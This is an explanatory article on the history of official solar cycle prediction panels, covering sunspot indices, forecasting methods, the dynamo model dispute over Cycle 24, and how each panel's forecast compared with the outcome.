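# Solar cycle prediction panels and what their record teaches about expert forecasts of AI

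## Sunspot cycles and the people who forecast them

A solar cycle prediction panel is a group of solar physicists who meet about once every eleven years to forecast how strong the next cycle of sunspots will be. Agencies in the United States have convened four panels, in 1989, 1996, 2006 and 2019. The 2006 panel debated until 2009, and its final forecast came close to the actual peak. The other three forecasts missed the peak by a quarter to a third. Four forecasts are a small sample, but all were public and concerned the same quantity, and observers now know all four outcomes. This longer record makes a useful comparison for expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), the first of which have only recently come due.

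### Counting spots

Sunspots are dark patches on the Sun where intense magnetic fields loop up through the surface. The field in a spot is strong enough to choke off the flow of heat from below, which leaves the patch cooler and darker than its surroundings, as Hathaway explains in *The Solar Cycle* (2015). Chinese observers recorded spots more than 2,000 years ago, but nobody established that their number rises and falls regularly until 1844, when Heinrich Schwabe reported a cycle of about ten years from 18 years of his own counts. Rudolf Wolf, working in Bern and later in Zürich, then turned the counts into an index:

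R = k(10g + n)

Here g is the number of sunspot groups on a given day, n is the number of individual spots, and k is a correction factor for the observer. Wolf gave groups ten times the weight of single spots because groups are far easier to identify. With k equal to 1, a day with three groups and twenty spots scores 50. A day with only one spot scores 11, since that spot also counts as a group.

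Wolf extended the monthly record back to 1749 using older observers' notes, so Cycle 1 is the one that began in 1755. Since 1981 the SIDC, a data centre at the Royal Observatory of Belgium in Brussels, has kept the official count. The count now draws on more than 85 stations worldwide, according to Pesnell (2020), in *Lessons learned from predictions of Solar Cycle 24*.

Daily and monthly counts are noisy, so forecasters work with the smoothed sunspot number, a 13-month running average. If m₀ is the mean count for the month in question, m₋₆ the mean six months earlier and m₆ the mean six months later, then

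smoothed number = (m₋₆ + 2m₋₅ + … + 2m₀ + … + 2m₅ + m₆) / 24

The two end months get half weight, so the thirteen months together count as one year. A cycle's peak is its highest smoothed value, which can be well below the highest monthly mean. In February 2014 the monthly mean reached 102.3, but the smoothed peak of that cycle, two months later, was 81.9 (both on the scale then in use). Each average also includes the following six months, so nobody can identify a peak or a minimum until some time after it has passed. *Solar cycle prediction* (Petrovay, 2019) puts this delay at about a year for a minimum.

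A solar cycle runs from one solar minimum to the next and lasts 11.0 years on average, with a range from 9.0 to 13.6. Activity usually climbs for three or four years and then declines for seven or eight, and strong cycles climb faster than weak ones (the Waldmeier effect). Peak heights vary much more than cycle lengths. On the current scale, the smallest peak in the official table, SIDC's *Cycles durations*, is 81.2 for Cycle 6 in 1816, and the largest is 285.0 for Cycle 19 in 1958, three and a half times as high. Petrovay gives a mean peak of 179 and a standard deviation of 57, and forecasters try to predict the next peak with a smaller error than that.

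### Two scales for the same Sun

On 1 July 2015 the SIDC replaced the whole sunspot series (Version 1) with a recalibrated one (Version 2). Most of the difference is a change of scale. Wolf's successors in Zürich counted more spots than he had, so they multiplied their counts by 0.6 to match his. Version 2 drops that factor, which by itself multiplies every value by five thirds.

The other changes in Version 2 correct earlier errors. Max Waldmeier, who took over in Zürich in the 1940s, counted a large spot as two, three or five, which inflated the numbers by 15 to 20%, according to Petrovay. Version 2 removes this inflation. It also raises the values for 1849 to 1864 by a further 14%, because Wolf had mixed Schwabe's lower counts with his own without correcting for them. For the years after 1947, the net increase is about 45%, according to SIDC's *Sunspot Number Version 2.0*.

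The table compares Hathaway's Version 1 peaks with the SIDC's Version 2 peaks for a few cycles. The averages come from slides that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) prepared for the 2019 panel's first announcement.

| Cycle | Peak, Version 1 | Peak, Version 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (smallest) | 48.7, May 1816 | 81.2, May 1816 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 98.0, February 1860 | 186.2, February 1860 | 1.90 |
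| 19 (largest) | 201.3, March 1958 | 285.0, March 1958 | 1.42 |
| 22 | 158.5, July 1989 | 212.5, November 1989 | 1.34 |
| 23 | 120.7, April 2000 | 180.3, November 2001 | 1.49 |
| 24 | 81.9, April 2014 | 116.4, April 2014 | 1.42 |
| Average of Cycles 1 to 24 | 112.7 | 179.4 | 1.59 |

No single multiplier converts one scale to the other. Cycle 24 peaked at about 82 on Version 1, which was 73% of the average peak, and at 116 on Version 2, which was only 65%. The recalibration also changed some dates. Cycle 23 had two peaks, and its official maximum moved from the first to the second, which came a year and a half later.

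A peak of 115 is ordinary for a cycle on Version 1 but one of the four weakest on record on Version 2. About half of the roughly 61 forecasts that the 2019 panel considered still used Version 1, so every sunspot figure from here on is labelled with its version. Version 2 is itself provisional. *Reconstructing the International Sunspot Number* (Lefevre, 2026) reports that the historical series still has discrepancies of scale, and that the Brussels centre plans a new major version once a database of all the historical observations is running in 2027.

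### Where the cycle comes from

The sunspot cycle is driven by changes in the Sun's magnetic field. Around solar minimum, the field runs roughly from pole to pole and is strongest near the poles. The Sun's equator rotates faster than its higher latitudes, and over several years this difference winds the field into much stronger bands that run east to west below the surface. Where a band becomes strong enough, it rises and breaks through the surface as a pair of spots with opposite magnetic polarity. Each pair is slightly tilted, with the trailing spot nearer the pole. As the spots decay, the leading polarity drifts towards the equator and cancels against the opposite polarity from the other hemisphere, while a slow surface flow carries the trailing polarity to the pole. There it cancels the old polar field around solar maximum, then builds a new one with the opposite sign. The next cycle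 starts from this reversed field, so the magnetic pattern takes two sunspot cycles, about 22 years, to repeat. Karak (2026), in *Solar Cycle Prediction*, lists the evidence for this account, including a strong correlation between the polar field around minimum and the height of the following cycle. Much remains unexplained, including why the sunspot zones drift towards the equator, and Hathaway calls the cycle one of the oldest and biggest unsolved problems in solar physics.

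### Ways to forecast the next peak

The two simplest methods are the climatological forecast, that the next cycle will equal the average of all past cycles, and the persistence forecast, that it will equal the last one. Pesnell (2007), in *Predictions of Solar Cycle 24*, calculated both for that cycle on Version 1 and got 115 ± 40 from the average and 120 ± 45 from persistence. For Cycle 25, on Version 2, he got 180 ± 60 from the average and 115 ± 70 from persistence.

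The persistence forecast uses more recent information about the Sun than the climatological forecast, but its error band is wider because successive peaks are only weakly correlated. If σ is the standard deviation of the peaks and ρ is the correlation between one peak and the next, the climatological forecast has a typical (root-mean-square) error of σ, and the persistence forecast has an error of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Persistence is therefore more accurate only if ρ is above 0.5. Petrovay puts the correlation at 0.35, which makes the typical error of persistence about 14% larger than that of the plain average. As a compromise, a forecaster can average only the last few cycles, which panels classify as "recent climatology".

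Spectral methods treat the record as a sum of regular waves, estimate the waves by Fourier analysis and extend them into the future. The fit to the past looks excellent, but Pesnell objects that the forecast can only repeat patterns in the data. If the data include the Maunder Minimum, the nearly spotless decades from 1645 to 1715, the forecast will contain another such spell about every 400 years. Neural networks, which learn their own patterns from past data, are more flexible, but Pesnell suspects that most of them are still climatological forecasts, "with a hidden layer mystifying the reasons for the correlations".

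A precursor method predicts a solar cycle's strength from a measurement, taken before the cycle gets going, that tends to correlate with that strength. The polar field is the precursor with the clearest physical justification, but its record is short because regular measurements at the Wilcox Solar Observatory in California began only in 1976. Forecasters therefore also use stand-ins with longer records, especially disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field late in the old cycle, which observers have indexed since 1868.

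Some precursors use only the sunspot count. One that Petrovay describes predicts the coming peak, on the Version 2 scale, as 79 plus 1.52 times the smoothed sunspot number three years before minimum. When he wrote in 2019, the minimum had not yet arrived and the number three years before it could be no higher than 44.8, so the formula capped Cycle 25 at 147. The formula works because neighbouring cycles overlap by a year or two, and a strong new cycle rises steeply, which brings the minimum forward to a time when the old cycle is still fairly active. It therefore detects a cycle that has already begun and does little to explain its strength.

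Forecasters use two kinds of simulation to make predictions earlier than precursors allow. A surface flux transport model starts from the magnetic field of the observed spots and moves it across the Sun's surface with the measured flows, to estimate the polar field before minimum arrives. A dynamo model also includes the interior, and computes how the flows there stretch, twist and diffuse the field from one cycle to the next. Nobody can take measurements inside the Sun, so a modeller has to infer or assume much of what drives a dynamo simulation. Petrovay finds no sharp border between precursors and models, since a surface model in effect forecasts a precursor.

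### Who asks, and what a panel does

The most regular users of solar cycle forecasts are people with satellites in low orbits. An active Sun emits more extreme ultraviolet light and X-rays, which heat the upper atmosphere and make it denser at the altitudes where these satellites fly. The extra drag makes orbits decay sooner, and a strong maximum can take years off a satellite's life. According to Joselyn, Anderson and colleagues in *Solar Cycle 23 Project*, the 1996 panel had two NASA projects in mind. NASA had to plan when to raise the Hubble Space Telescope back to its proper height and how to assemble the International Space Station. Mission designers need the forecast early because a spacecraft may have to work through two whole cycles. Pesnell, who works at NASA, writes that predictions for such users "don't have to be physically correct but they do have to be usable".

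Radio amateurs follow the forecasts because long-distance short-wave signals travel best when the Sun is active, and Cycle 24 disappointed them. Operators of power grids and airlines that fly polar routes care about solar storms. A cycle forecast gives them a rough idea of how often storms will come, but not when. One of the fastest eruptions on record left the Sun in July 2012, in the middle of a weak cycle, and missed the Earth.

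Dozens of published forecasts contradict one another, and a panel exists so that these users don't have to choose among them. Doug Biesecker, a NOAA physicist who chaired the panel on Cycle 24 and co-chaired the next one, described the job in *Solar Opposites*, a Space.com news article, as creating a "single, clear voice for the user community". The panel's forecast is the official one for NOAA, NASA and the International Space Environment Service, a global network of warning centres.

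The procedure has changed little. The panel first asks researchers for forecasts. In the call for Cycle 25, Biesecker and Upton (2018) gave them about six weeks to respond and asked them to describe their method in detail and name its category. The categories included "Precursor", "Dynamo" and "Fun". Anyone who had used the historical sunspot record had to address the change of scale. The panel, which had twelve members in both 1996 and 2019, then sorts the forecasts by method and weighs the methods against each other. In 1996 it picked one representative forecast from each class, so that a class did not get more weight for having more forecasts.

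In the last step, the panel uses its judgement to combine the techniques into a consensus forecast. Joselyn and colleagues say that combining such different techniques is difficult, and that the members relied on their experience of how each had done before. The forecast gives a smoothed sunspot number and a date for the peak, each with a plus-or-minus range. The panel publishes it near solar minimum, about four or five years before the peak.

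## The first two official panels, 1989 and 1996

Before any official panel existed, forecasters compared their methods at international workshops. At Boulder, Colorado, in 1979 they collected 38 forecasts of Cycle 21. Of these, 18 came from the statistics of past cycles, 12 from precursors and eight from other methods. At Meudon, near Paris, in 1984 they listed 46 methods for Cycle 22, with 18 based on precursors, 13 on statistics, 13 on spectral analysis and two on the influence of the planets. Neither workshop issued an official number. The Meudon participants agreed that "there have not been any startling new developments in prediction techniques" since 1979, as quoted in Biesecker's *Solar Cycle 24 Prediction Panel Update*.

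Forecasting methods disagreed widely about the peak of Cycle 22. A 1989 review put the statistical forecasts at about 94, the precursor forecasts at 154 and extrapolations of the cycle's early rise at 191. *Did Predictions of the Maximum Sunspot Number for Solar Cycle No. 22 Come True?* (Kane, 1992) reports these figures and compares them with the actual peak of 159. (All sunspot numbers in this section are Version 1 unless marked otherwise.)

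### Cycle 22 and the Hubble telescope

Cycle 22 began in September 1986 and rose quickly. The first official panel issued its forecast in 1989, about three years into the cycle, so its members could use the observed rise as well as the precursors. They agreed on a peak of about 200, level with Cycle 19, the strongest on record. A NOAA paper of the time, *Predicted solar flare activity for the 1990s*, placed the expected maximum in the first quarter of 1990 and included a warning that the cycle "may prove to be the highest ever".

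The standard way to extrapolate an early rise was a method that A. G. McNish and J. V. Lincoln published in 1949. The forecaster averages past cycles year by year, counting from minimum, and measures how far the current cycle stands above or below that average. A regression on past cycles then gives the share of the gap, kₙ, that should remain a year later:

forecast for year n+1 = average for year n+1 + kₙ × (value in year n − average for year n)

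McNish and Lincoln recommended the method for one year ahead at most. Later forecasters extended it to the peak by feeding each forecast back in as the next starting value. Hathaway, Wilson and Reichmann (1999), in *A synthesis of solar cycle prediction techniques*, point out that an average curve ignores the Waldmeier effect, the tendency of strong cycles to peak sooner, so it is still climbing after a strong cycle has peaked. Cycle 22 took only 34 months to reach its peak. Since the precursor forecasts in the 1989 review centred on 154, the early rise probably accounts for most of the panel's error, although a few precursor forecasts ran as high as 208.

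NASA had a direct interest in the number because it was about to launch the Hubble Space Telescope and the active Sun had expanded the atmosphere. By mid-1989 planners had chosen an orbit about 610 kilometres up, which would take half of the space shuttle's available manoeuvring propellant to reach, according to AmericaSpace's *Eighth Wonder* (2024). Aviation Week's *March 26, 1990* (1990) reported that this was a record altitude for the shuttle, high enough to keep the $2 billion telescope safe until a reboost in about 1995.

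In April 1990, the month Hubble launched, the forecasters revised the official number because they were worried about the telescope's re-entry. Biesecker's slide on this is titled "Oops, we better reconsider". The majority lowered the forecast to about 170, while a minority held that the peak had already passed.

The minority was right. The smoothed number had peaked at 159 in July 1989, nine months before the revision. On Version 2 the official peak falls in November 1989, still five months before the revision. But the evidence at the time was thin, because the smoothing delay meant that the series available in April 1990 could run only to September 1989, two months past the peak. The latest monthly figures also favoured the majority. NOAA's report in the April 1990 issue of SolarNews (1990), a newsletter for solar physicists, noted a slight increase in activity in March.

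The minority's point about sunspots did not mean that satellites were safe. At a workshop in Leura, Australia, in October 1989, solar physicists had already discussed how the date of maximum depends on what one measures. *Leura Solar-Terrestrial Prediction Workshop Solar Working Group Report* (Lantos, Ai and colleagues, 1990) records that the Sun's radio emission at a wavelength of 10.7 centimetres and the light of its outer atmosphere peak later than the sunspots do. Large flares also continued. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Solar Cycle Number 22* ranks active regions by their X-ray flares and puts one from June 1991 first, well ahead of the region behind the disturbances of March 1989.

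The 1989 forecast was about 26% too high, even though it was made in the year of the peak. The revised forecast was only 7% too high, but it was made after the peak.

### The geomagnetic precursor

Precursor methods nevertheless came out of the 1980s with a good reputation, and most of them relied on the Earth's magnetic field. In 1966 the Soviet geophysicist A. I. Ohl showed that the level of magnetic disturbance on Earth late in one sunspot cycle goes with the height of the next. This was puzzling, since the Sun can disturb the Earth but the Earth cannot affect the Sun. Kenneth Schatten and colleagues proposed an explanation in 1978:

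1. Around solar minimum, the Sun's polar field is strong and large coronal holes, regions of thin gas and open magnetic field, sit over the poles.
2. Fast streams of solar wind leave these holes and disturb the Earth's magnetic field. Few sunspots and flares are present to add disturbances of their own.
3. The same polar field seeds the next cycle's sunspots.

Magnetic disturbance around minimum is therefore an indirect measure of the polar field. Forecasters usually measure the disturbance with the aa index, which combines readings from two stations on nearly opposite sides of the globe, in England and Australia.

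Hathaway and colleagues worked out three versions of the method. Ohl's version uses the lowest smoothed value of aa, which usually comes at or just after sunspot minimum:

next peak = 8.9 + 7.20 × (lowest aa)

Joan Feynman's version first removes the part of the index that rises and falls with the current sunspot number R, which is about 6.8 + 0.11R. What remains reaches its own peak around or before sunspot minimum, and the next sunspot peak is 7.8 + 9.26 times that value. Richard Thompson's version counts the days with a disturbed magnetic field over a whole cycle. That count grows with the strength of both the current cycle and the next one, so subtracting the known peak leaves an estimate of the unknown one:

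next peak = 19.8 + 0.452 × (disturbed days) − (last peak)

Hathaway and colleagues tested these rules on Cycles 19 to 22, recalculating each rule using only data from before the cycle being predicted. Thompson's had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 18, Feynman's 26 and Ohl's 31, compared with 60 for the plain average of all earlier cycles. These results gave a panel good reason to prefer precursors.

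Kane used two formulas, one based only on the lowest value of the aa index and the other adding the sunspot number at minimum. The second fitted Cycles 12 to 20 more closely, with a correlation of 0.965 against 0.889, but it forecast about 130 for Cycle 22. The simpler formula forecast 170, which was nearer to the actual 159. With only nine past cycles, a closer fit was a poor guide to which formula would forecast better. The lowest aa value was also ambiguous because the index dipped twice around the 1986 minimum, and using the first dip raised the simpler formula's forecast from 170 to 208.

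### The 1996 panel and its six classes

The second panel met in Boulder in September 1996, close to solar minimum, so it had no rising cycle to observe. It sorted 28 forecasts into six classes. The table gives the representative value for each class and its error against the actual peak, 120.7 in April 2000.

| Class | Forecast | Error | Peak within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even/odd behaviour | 200 ± 35 | +66% | No |
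| Precursor | 160 ± 20 | +33% | No |
| Spectral | 155 ± 25 | +28% | No |
| Recent climatology (Cycle 18 onwards) | 155 ± 30 | +28% | No |
| Neural networks | 140 ± 30 | +16% | Yes |
| Climatology (all cycles) | 115 ± 40 | −5% | Yes |
| **Panel consensus** | **160 ± 30** | **+33%** | **No** |

The panel gave the most weight to precursor methods because they had performed best in the past, and its consensus equalled the precursor value. Joselyn and colleagues note that four of the six classes of prediction method broadly agreed. The panel expected a cycle much like the previous two, peaking around March 2000. On the sunspot scale then in use, that date was right to within a month. On Version 2 of the sunspot number, the official maximum is the second peak, in November 2001, which falls outside the panel's range of January 1999 to June 2001.

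### Why the even/odd rule pointed high

The highest forecast relied on a pattern in past cycles. In each of the last six pairs, the odd-numbered cycle had been stronger than the even-numbered cycle before it. *An Early Estimate for the Size of Cycle 23* lists the differences, which range from 13.3 to 53.9 and average 40.3. Adding that average to Cycle 22's peak of 158.5 gives about 199 for Cycle 23, which would roughly match the strongest cycle on record.

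Wilson, Hathaway and Reichmann (1996), in *Prelude to Cycle 23*, got 202 ± 35 from a regression on five pairs and 177 ± 62 by extending the upward trend since Cycle 12. Based on these and other methods, they expected Cycle 23 to be probably the second largest on record. All three worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and Hathaway also sat on the panel.

The rule had no physical explanation that anyone could test. Schatten, in *Solar Activity Forecasting for Use in Orbit Prediction*, called it a small statistical fluke. The twentieth century had supplied only four pairs of cycles when the panel met. The first pair set the direction of the rule, so only the next three tested it, and three agreements happen by chance one time in eight. Among earlier pairs, the odd cycle was the weaker one in 4–5 and 8–9, according to the peaks that Hathaway and colleagues tabulate. The rule therefore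 held in eight of ten pairs, and coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about one time in nine. The slope that links an even cycle to the following odd one also changed by a factor of two between the calculations for Cycle 19 and Cycle 21.

The panel was cautious about this forecast. It noted that conditions in 1996 did not resemble those before Cycle 19 and judged a new record unlikely. Cycle 23 then broke the pattern by peaking well below Cycle 22.

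### Why the precursors pointed high

The precursor forecasts had a better foundation, but the panel met too early for them. Ohl's rule needs the minimum of the aa index, which came in May 1997, eight months after the meeting. Wilson and colleagues estimated it at 21.0 by extending the upward trend in past minima. The actual minimum was 17.5 in Hathaway and colleagues' smoothing. Their version of Ohl's rule gives a peak of 160 for a minimum of 21.0, but 135 for 17.5. Schatten, who served on the panel, also blames the late minimum for part of the error.

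It cannot explain the whole error, because the other two rules did not depend on that minimum. With the final counts for Cycle 22, Thompson's rule gives 153 and Feynman's gives 154, about 32 and 33 points above the actual peak. The rules' standard errors were only 17 and 13. Hathaway and colleagues combined the two into a forecast of 154 ± 21, which they described as a 95% range, and the actual peak fell below it. Tests on four past cycles had made the rules look more precise than they were.

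The panel's single precursor class also combined methods that gave different forecasts. Schatten's group worked directly from the Sun's magnetic field instead of from its effects on Earth, and forecast 138 ± 30 in 1996. Schatten later split the class into a geomagnetic value of 160 and a solar value of 138. The solar value was still 14% too high, but its range included the outcome.

### Why the plain average came closest

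Predicting the average of all past cycles had looked like the worst method available. In Hathaway and colleagues' test, it underpredicted cycles 19 to 22 by 95, 9, 54 and 49 points. Those four cycles included the three strongest on record, and the panel's members thought recent cycles were a better guide than the full record. When they reviewed new forecasts a year later, they discounted those that predicted an average or weak cycle because "they each relied on the entire record of cycle activity" (Solar Cycle 23 Panel, 1997).

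The recent run of strong cycles influenced several classes of method at once. Recent climatology averaged only the cycles from 18 onwards, and four of those five were unusually strong. The even/odd rule added 40 points to a peak that was already high, and the rising trend method relied on peaks continuing to rise. But the correlation between successive peaks is only 0.35, so a cycle 44 points above the average of 115 should be followed, on average, by one about 15 points above it, at roughly 130. A forecast of 130 would have missed by 8% instead of 33%.

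Neural networks came second for a similar reason. Schatten, like Pesnell, thinks their forecasts end up close to the average after they have followed a cycle for about a year. The average also had some luck. It typically misses by about 40 points, so a miss of 6 is weak evidence of how it would do the next time.

### Two chances to revise

The panel met again in September 1997, at Sacramento Peak in New Mexico, with another year of data. It considered ten new forecasts and two updated ones, and kept its forecast of 160. One of the methods it considered was Marshall's version of the McNish-Lincoln method, which gave a range with its middle at about 103 and its 95th percentile at about 180. The panel noted that Marshall recommends the 95th percentile to spacecraft designers, and that this figure lay within the panel's own range. The high figure is sensible for designers because underestimating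 drag does more harm than overestimating it, but the middle figure was closer to the outcome than the panel's 160.

Richard Thompson, a panel member who had devised the disturbed-days rule, gave his colleagues a reason to set the low figure aside. He presented an analysis of past cycles showing that a cycle's early rise is a poor predictor of its eventual height. This was a reasonable lesson after 1989.

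The panel also had to decide when the cycle had begun. The smoothed sunspot number reached its minimum in May 1996, but Karen Harvey, another member, pointed out that old-cycle spots outnumbered new-cycle spots until December. The panel chose October 1996 as the "effective onset". A later starting date makes the same sunspot counts look like a steeper rise, and Jerry Owens of Marshall showed that this raised the peak predicted by the McNish-Lincoln method.

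By its third meeting, on Nantucket Island in October 1998, the panel had two years of data on the new cycle. It kept its forecast of 160, moved the expected date of the peak to April 2000 and redrew the curve to better match the observed rise, according to three members, Thomson, Thompson and Joselyn. Marshall's forecast of 154, the closest rival, also seemed to be holding up. Hathaway and colleagues fitted a standard cycle shape to the data up to January 1999, combined the result with their precursors, and lowered their forecast only slightly, to 146 ± 20. The actual peak, about fifteen months later, was below both that range and the official forecast's range.

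### The call for a physical basis

The 1996 panel largely agreed with critics that long-range solar forecasts had little physics behind them and too little data. It asked for research that would give forecasting "a physical – rather than empirical – basis". The working group at Leura had made much the same request in 1989, when it recommended that prediction techniques be based on the physics of solar activity.

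Even the precursor methods were only partly physical. Forecasters could explain why a strong polar field should lead to a strong cycle, but they estimated the size of the effect with a regression on about ten past cycles. Hathaway and colleagues wrote in 1999 that the ideal forecast would start a model of the Sun's magnetic dynamo from current observations, but that neither the model nor many of the necessary observations existed yet.

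## The divided panel on Cycle 24, 2006 to 2009

Ten years after the 1996 panel asked for forecasts with a physical basis, solar physicists had two, and they contradicted each other. In March 2006 Dikpati, de Toma and Gilman, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, published *Predicting the strength of solar cycle 24 using a flux-transport dynamo-based tool* (2006). Their dynamo model gave Cycle 24 a peak 30 to 50% higher than that of Cycle 23. A year later Choudhuri, Chatterjee and Jiang, in *Predicting solar cycle 24 with a solar dynamo model*, used a model of the same family and got a peak about 35% lower. That meant about 155 to 180 in one case and about 80 in the other. (All sunspot numbers in this section are Version 1 unless marked otherwise.)

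The third official panel, which NASA funded and Biesecker chaired, first met in October 2006. Several of its twelve voting members, including Dikpati, had already taken sides. Hathaway and Thompson had forecast 160 and 180 from the geomagnetic record. Leif Svalgaard had forecast about 70 from the Sun's polar field, and Pesnell also thought the polar field was the best guide. The 45 forecasts in Pesnell's table for the panel ranged from 42 to 185, with 21 above the long-term average of 115, 20 below it and four on it.

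The disagreement was hard to explain because the geomagnetic and polar methods had agreed ten years earlier. Hathaway expected a big cycle because disturbances of Earth's magnetic field had peaked strongly in 2003. According to *Solar Opposites*, he compared his approach to listening for a distant freight train and guessing its size. Pesnell pointed out that the polar field was only about half as strong as at the previous minimum.

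### Two routes to the bottom of the convection zone

The dynamo modellers agreed on most of how the cycle works. In their models, the Sun's rotation winds the north–south (poloidal) magnetic field into an east–west (toroidal) field in the tachocline, a thin layer about 200,000 kilometres below the surface. Decaying sunspots then leave new poloidal field at the surface, a step known as the Babcock–Leighton process. This field can feed a later cycle only after it has travelled back down to the tachocline.

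Two processes can take it there. One is the meridional circulation, a slow flow that runs towards the poles near the surface, sinks, and returns towards the equator deep inside the Sun. Dikpati (2008), in *Predicting cycle 24 using various dynamo-based tools*, estimated that this conveyor belt needs about 20 years to carry field from the middle latitudes at the surface to the middle latitudes at the bottom. The other process is diffusion. Turbulent gas spreads the field in every direction, including straight down, at a rate set by a number called the diffusivity, η. A rough rule for the time that diffusion needs to work through a layer of depth L is

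time ≈ L² / (π²η)

With L at 2.1 × 10¹⁰ cm and Dikpati's diffusivity of 5 × 10¹⁰ cm² per second, the rule gives a diffusion time of about 28 years, so the flow delivers the field first. With 10¹² cm² per second, the order of magnitude Choudhuri's group preferred, the time is about a year and a half, so diffusion delivers the field well before the flow does.

Whether the flow or diffusion carries the field determines how many past cycles contribute to the next one, which solar physicists call the Sun's memory. If the flow carries it, the fields of up to three earlier cycles combine to make the next cycle's toroidal field. Cycle 24 would then draw on Cycles 21 and 22, which were both strong. If diffusion carries it, only the field left by the most recent cycle matters, and Cycle 23 had left a weak one.

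Surface measurements could not settle the disagreement over diffusivity, and a fairly small difference in the assumed value could change the result. Dikpati reported that her own model's memory shrinks from three cycles to one when the diffusivity in the bulk of the convection zone rises to 2 × 10¹¹, only four times the value she used.

In *Exploring the Physical Basis of Solar Cycle Predictions*, Yeates, Nandy and Mackay (2007) varied the flow speed and the diffusivity in one computer code while keeping everything else the same. They added random fluctuations to the process that makes new poloidal field. The model's memory of past cycles lasted up to three cycles when the flow dominated and mainly one cycle when diffusion did. Strong diffusion also more naturally reproduced the observed link between a cycle's length and its height, which is some evidence for a short memory. Their code was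 the one Choudhuri's group used, so this was not a wholly independent check.

Later work, which was not available to the panel in the spring of 2007, moved further in the same direction. *Solar Cycle Propagation, Memory, and Prediction* (2013) looked for the memory in a century of indirect magnetic records, and its results count against models in which the flow carries nearly all the magnetic field. It also cites a 2012 finding by Karak and Nandy that turbulent pumping, in which convection drags field downwards, removes the long memory in either kind of model.

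### A forecast from past sunspots

Dikpati's group drove their model with the record of sunspot areas, which goes back to the 1870s. A self-contained dynamo model calculates its poloidal field from its toroidal field. The group replaced that link with a surface source whose strength followed the observed spots. The flow speed fixes the length of the model's cycles, but real cycles vary in length, so the group stretched or compressed each observed cycle to 10.75 years. They started the simulation at Cycle 12 and used the first few cycles to load the conveyor belt with magnetic field.

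For Cycles 16 to 23, the correlation between the simulated toroidal field and the observed peaks was 0.987. The forecast for Cycle 24 was about 50% above Cycle 23 with a constant flow speed, and about 30% above it with the slowdown observed since 1996. Scientific American's *New Model Predicts Timing and Intensity of Solar Storms* reported that the model had been more than 98% effective on the past eight cycles.

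That figure deserves more suspicion than it got, because the modellers already knew the eight peaks and a simpler model suggested another source for the good fit. Robert Cameron and Manfred Schüssler used a one-dimensional model of magnetic field moving across the solar surface, and found that the amount of field crossing the equator late in a cycle had a correlation of 0.90 with the next peak. When they replaced the smoothed sunspot data with daily observations, the correlation fell to 0.45. They also ran 1,000 trials with random sequences of past cycles and got a median correlation of 0.83, provided they knew exactly when the last minimum came. One cycle in a random sequence contains no information about the next, so the skill must have come from knowing when the minimum occurred. Smoothing the data had let the overlap between neighbouring cycles affect the calculation.

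Dikpati read the same study more favourably. Cameron and Schüssler's model had also forecast a strong Cycle 24, and the polar field it computed predicted the next peak poorly. She conceded that her own model's correlation dropped from 0.96 to 0.85 when she averaged the spot data over one solar rotation instead of thirteen and compared the output with those finer data. She also objected to the polar field method on geometrical grounds. Observers measure the field at the surface that points into or out of the Sun, but the Sun's rotation stretches field that runs along lines of longitude. Below the surface, that field could be either strong or weak when the polar field is weak.

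### A forecast from the polar field

Choudhuri's group thought that no model could compute the poloidal field from sunspots, because the Babcock–Leighton process is partly random. Spot pairs differ in tilt and latitude, and the field they leave depends on both. For example, Cycle 20 was much weaker than Cycle 22 but left a stronger polar field. The group argued that if the process is partly random, Dikpati's method "should in principle not work", however well it fitted past cycles.

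So they measured the outcome of the random step and calculated only what follows it. They ran their model to a solar minimum, stopped it, and rescaled the poloidal field in the outer fifth of the Sun's radius to match the observed polar field. Then they ran it to the next minimum and repeated the correction. They treated the minimum before Cycle 23 as typical, and the correction factors for the minima before Cycles 21 to 24 were 1.25, 1.23, 1.0 and 0.60. The simulation followed Cycles 21 to 23 well and predicted a very weak Cycle 24. The model's sunspot numbers had no absolute scale, so they scaled the curve to fit the observations.

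Svalgaard, with Edward Cliver and Yohsuke Kamide, had left out the simulation altogether. In 2005 they assumed that a cycle's peak is proportional to the polar field at the preceding minimum:

next peak = k × (polar field at minimum)

They expressed the field as a single number, the dipole moment, in microteslas. The table gives the values that Choudhuri's group took from their work, along with the ratio k for each cycle.

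| Cycle | Dipole moment before it (μT) | Peak | Ratio k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 250 | 164.5 | 0.66 |
| 22 | 245.1 | 158.5 | 0.65 |
| 23 | 200.8 | 120.8 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 119.3 | 81.9 (not yet known) | 0.69 |

Ratios of 0.60 to 0.66 give a Cycle 24 peak between 72 and 79. Svalgaard's group published a forecast of 75 ± 8 nine years before the peak, and the actual value fell within that range. At the panel's meeting he changed the forecast to 70 ± 2, which was further from the actual value and had a much narrower error range.

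Jiang, Chatterjee and Choudhuri (2007) acknowledged in *Solar activity forecast with a dynamo model* that the formula was based on three data points. To test it on earlier cycles, they estimated past polar fields from two indirect measures. Estimates from the positions of dark filaments on the Sun supported the formula back to the early twentieth century. Counts of bright specks near the poles fitted it considerably worse, mainly because they implied fairly strong polar fields before two of the century's weakest cycles. The researchers preferred the filament estimates, but thought nobody would ever know for sure how strong the field had been at the minima before those two cycles.

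Jiang and colleagues also withdrew part of their own account. The conveyor belt is too slow to carry the polar field down to the tachocline, where it would become the next cycle's toroidal field, in the roughly five years between a minimum and the following maximum. Their first paper had said that the flow in their model was faster than in Dikpati's, an explanation they now called "erroneous". In their revised account, the polar field indicates the next cycle's strength because both come from the same source, the poloidal field that decaying spots create at middle latitudes. The surface flow carries some of this field to the pole, where observers see it at minimum, while the rest diffuses straight down to the tachocline and supplies the next cycle.

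*Are solar cycles predictable?* (2007) objected that researchers who based their predictions on the polar field had never supported their idea with a mathematical dynamo model, and that Choudhuri's group had rescaled the field arbitrarily. It called Dikpati's work the first serious attempt to forecast with such a model.

### Eleven votes and two forecasts

The panel met in March 2007 and agreed on when the next cycle would start. Sunspots with the new cycle's polarity had not yet appeared at high latitudes, and the Sun's outer atmosphere had not yet settled into the simple shape typical of a minimum. The Solar Cycle 24 Prediction Panel (2007) therefore put the minimum in March 2008, give or take six months. It gave two possibilities for the peak sunspot number, 140 ± 20 in October 2011 or 90 ± 10 in August 2012, and promised to choose between them within a year of the minimum.

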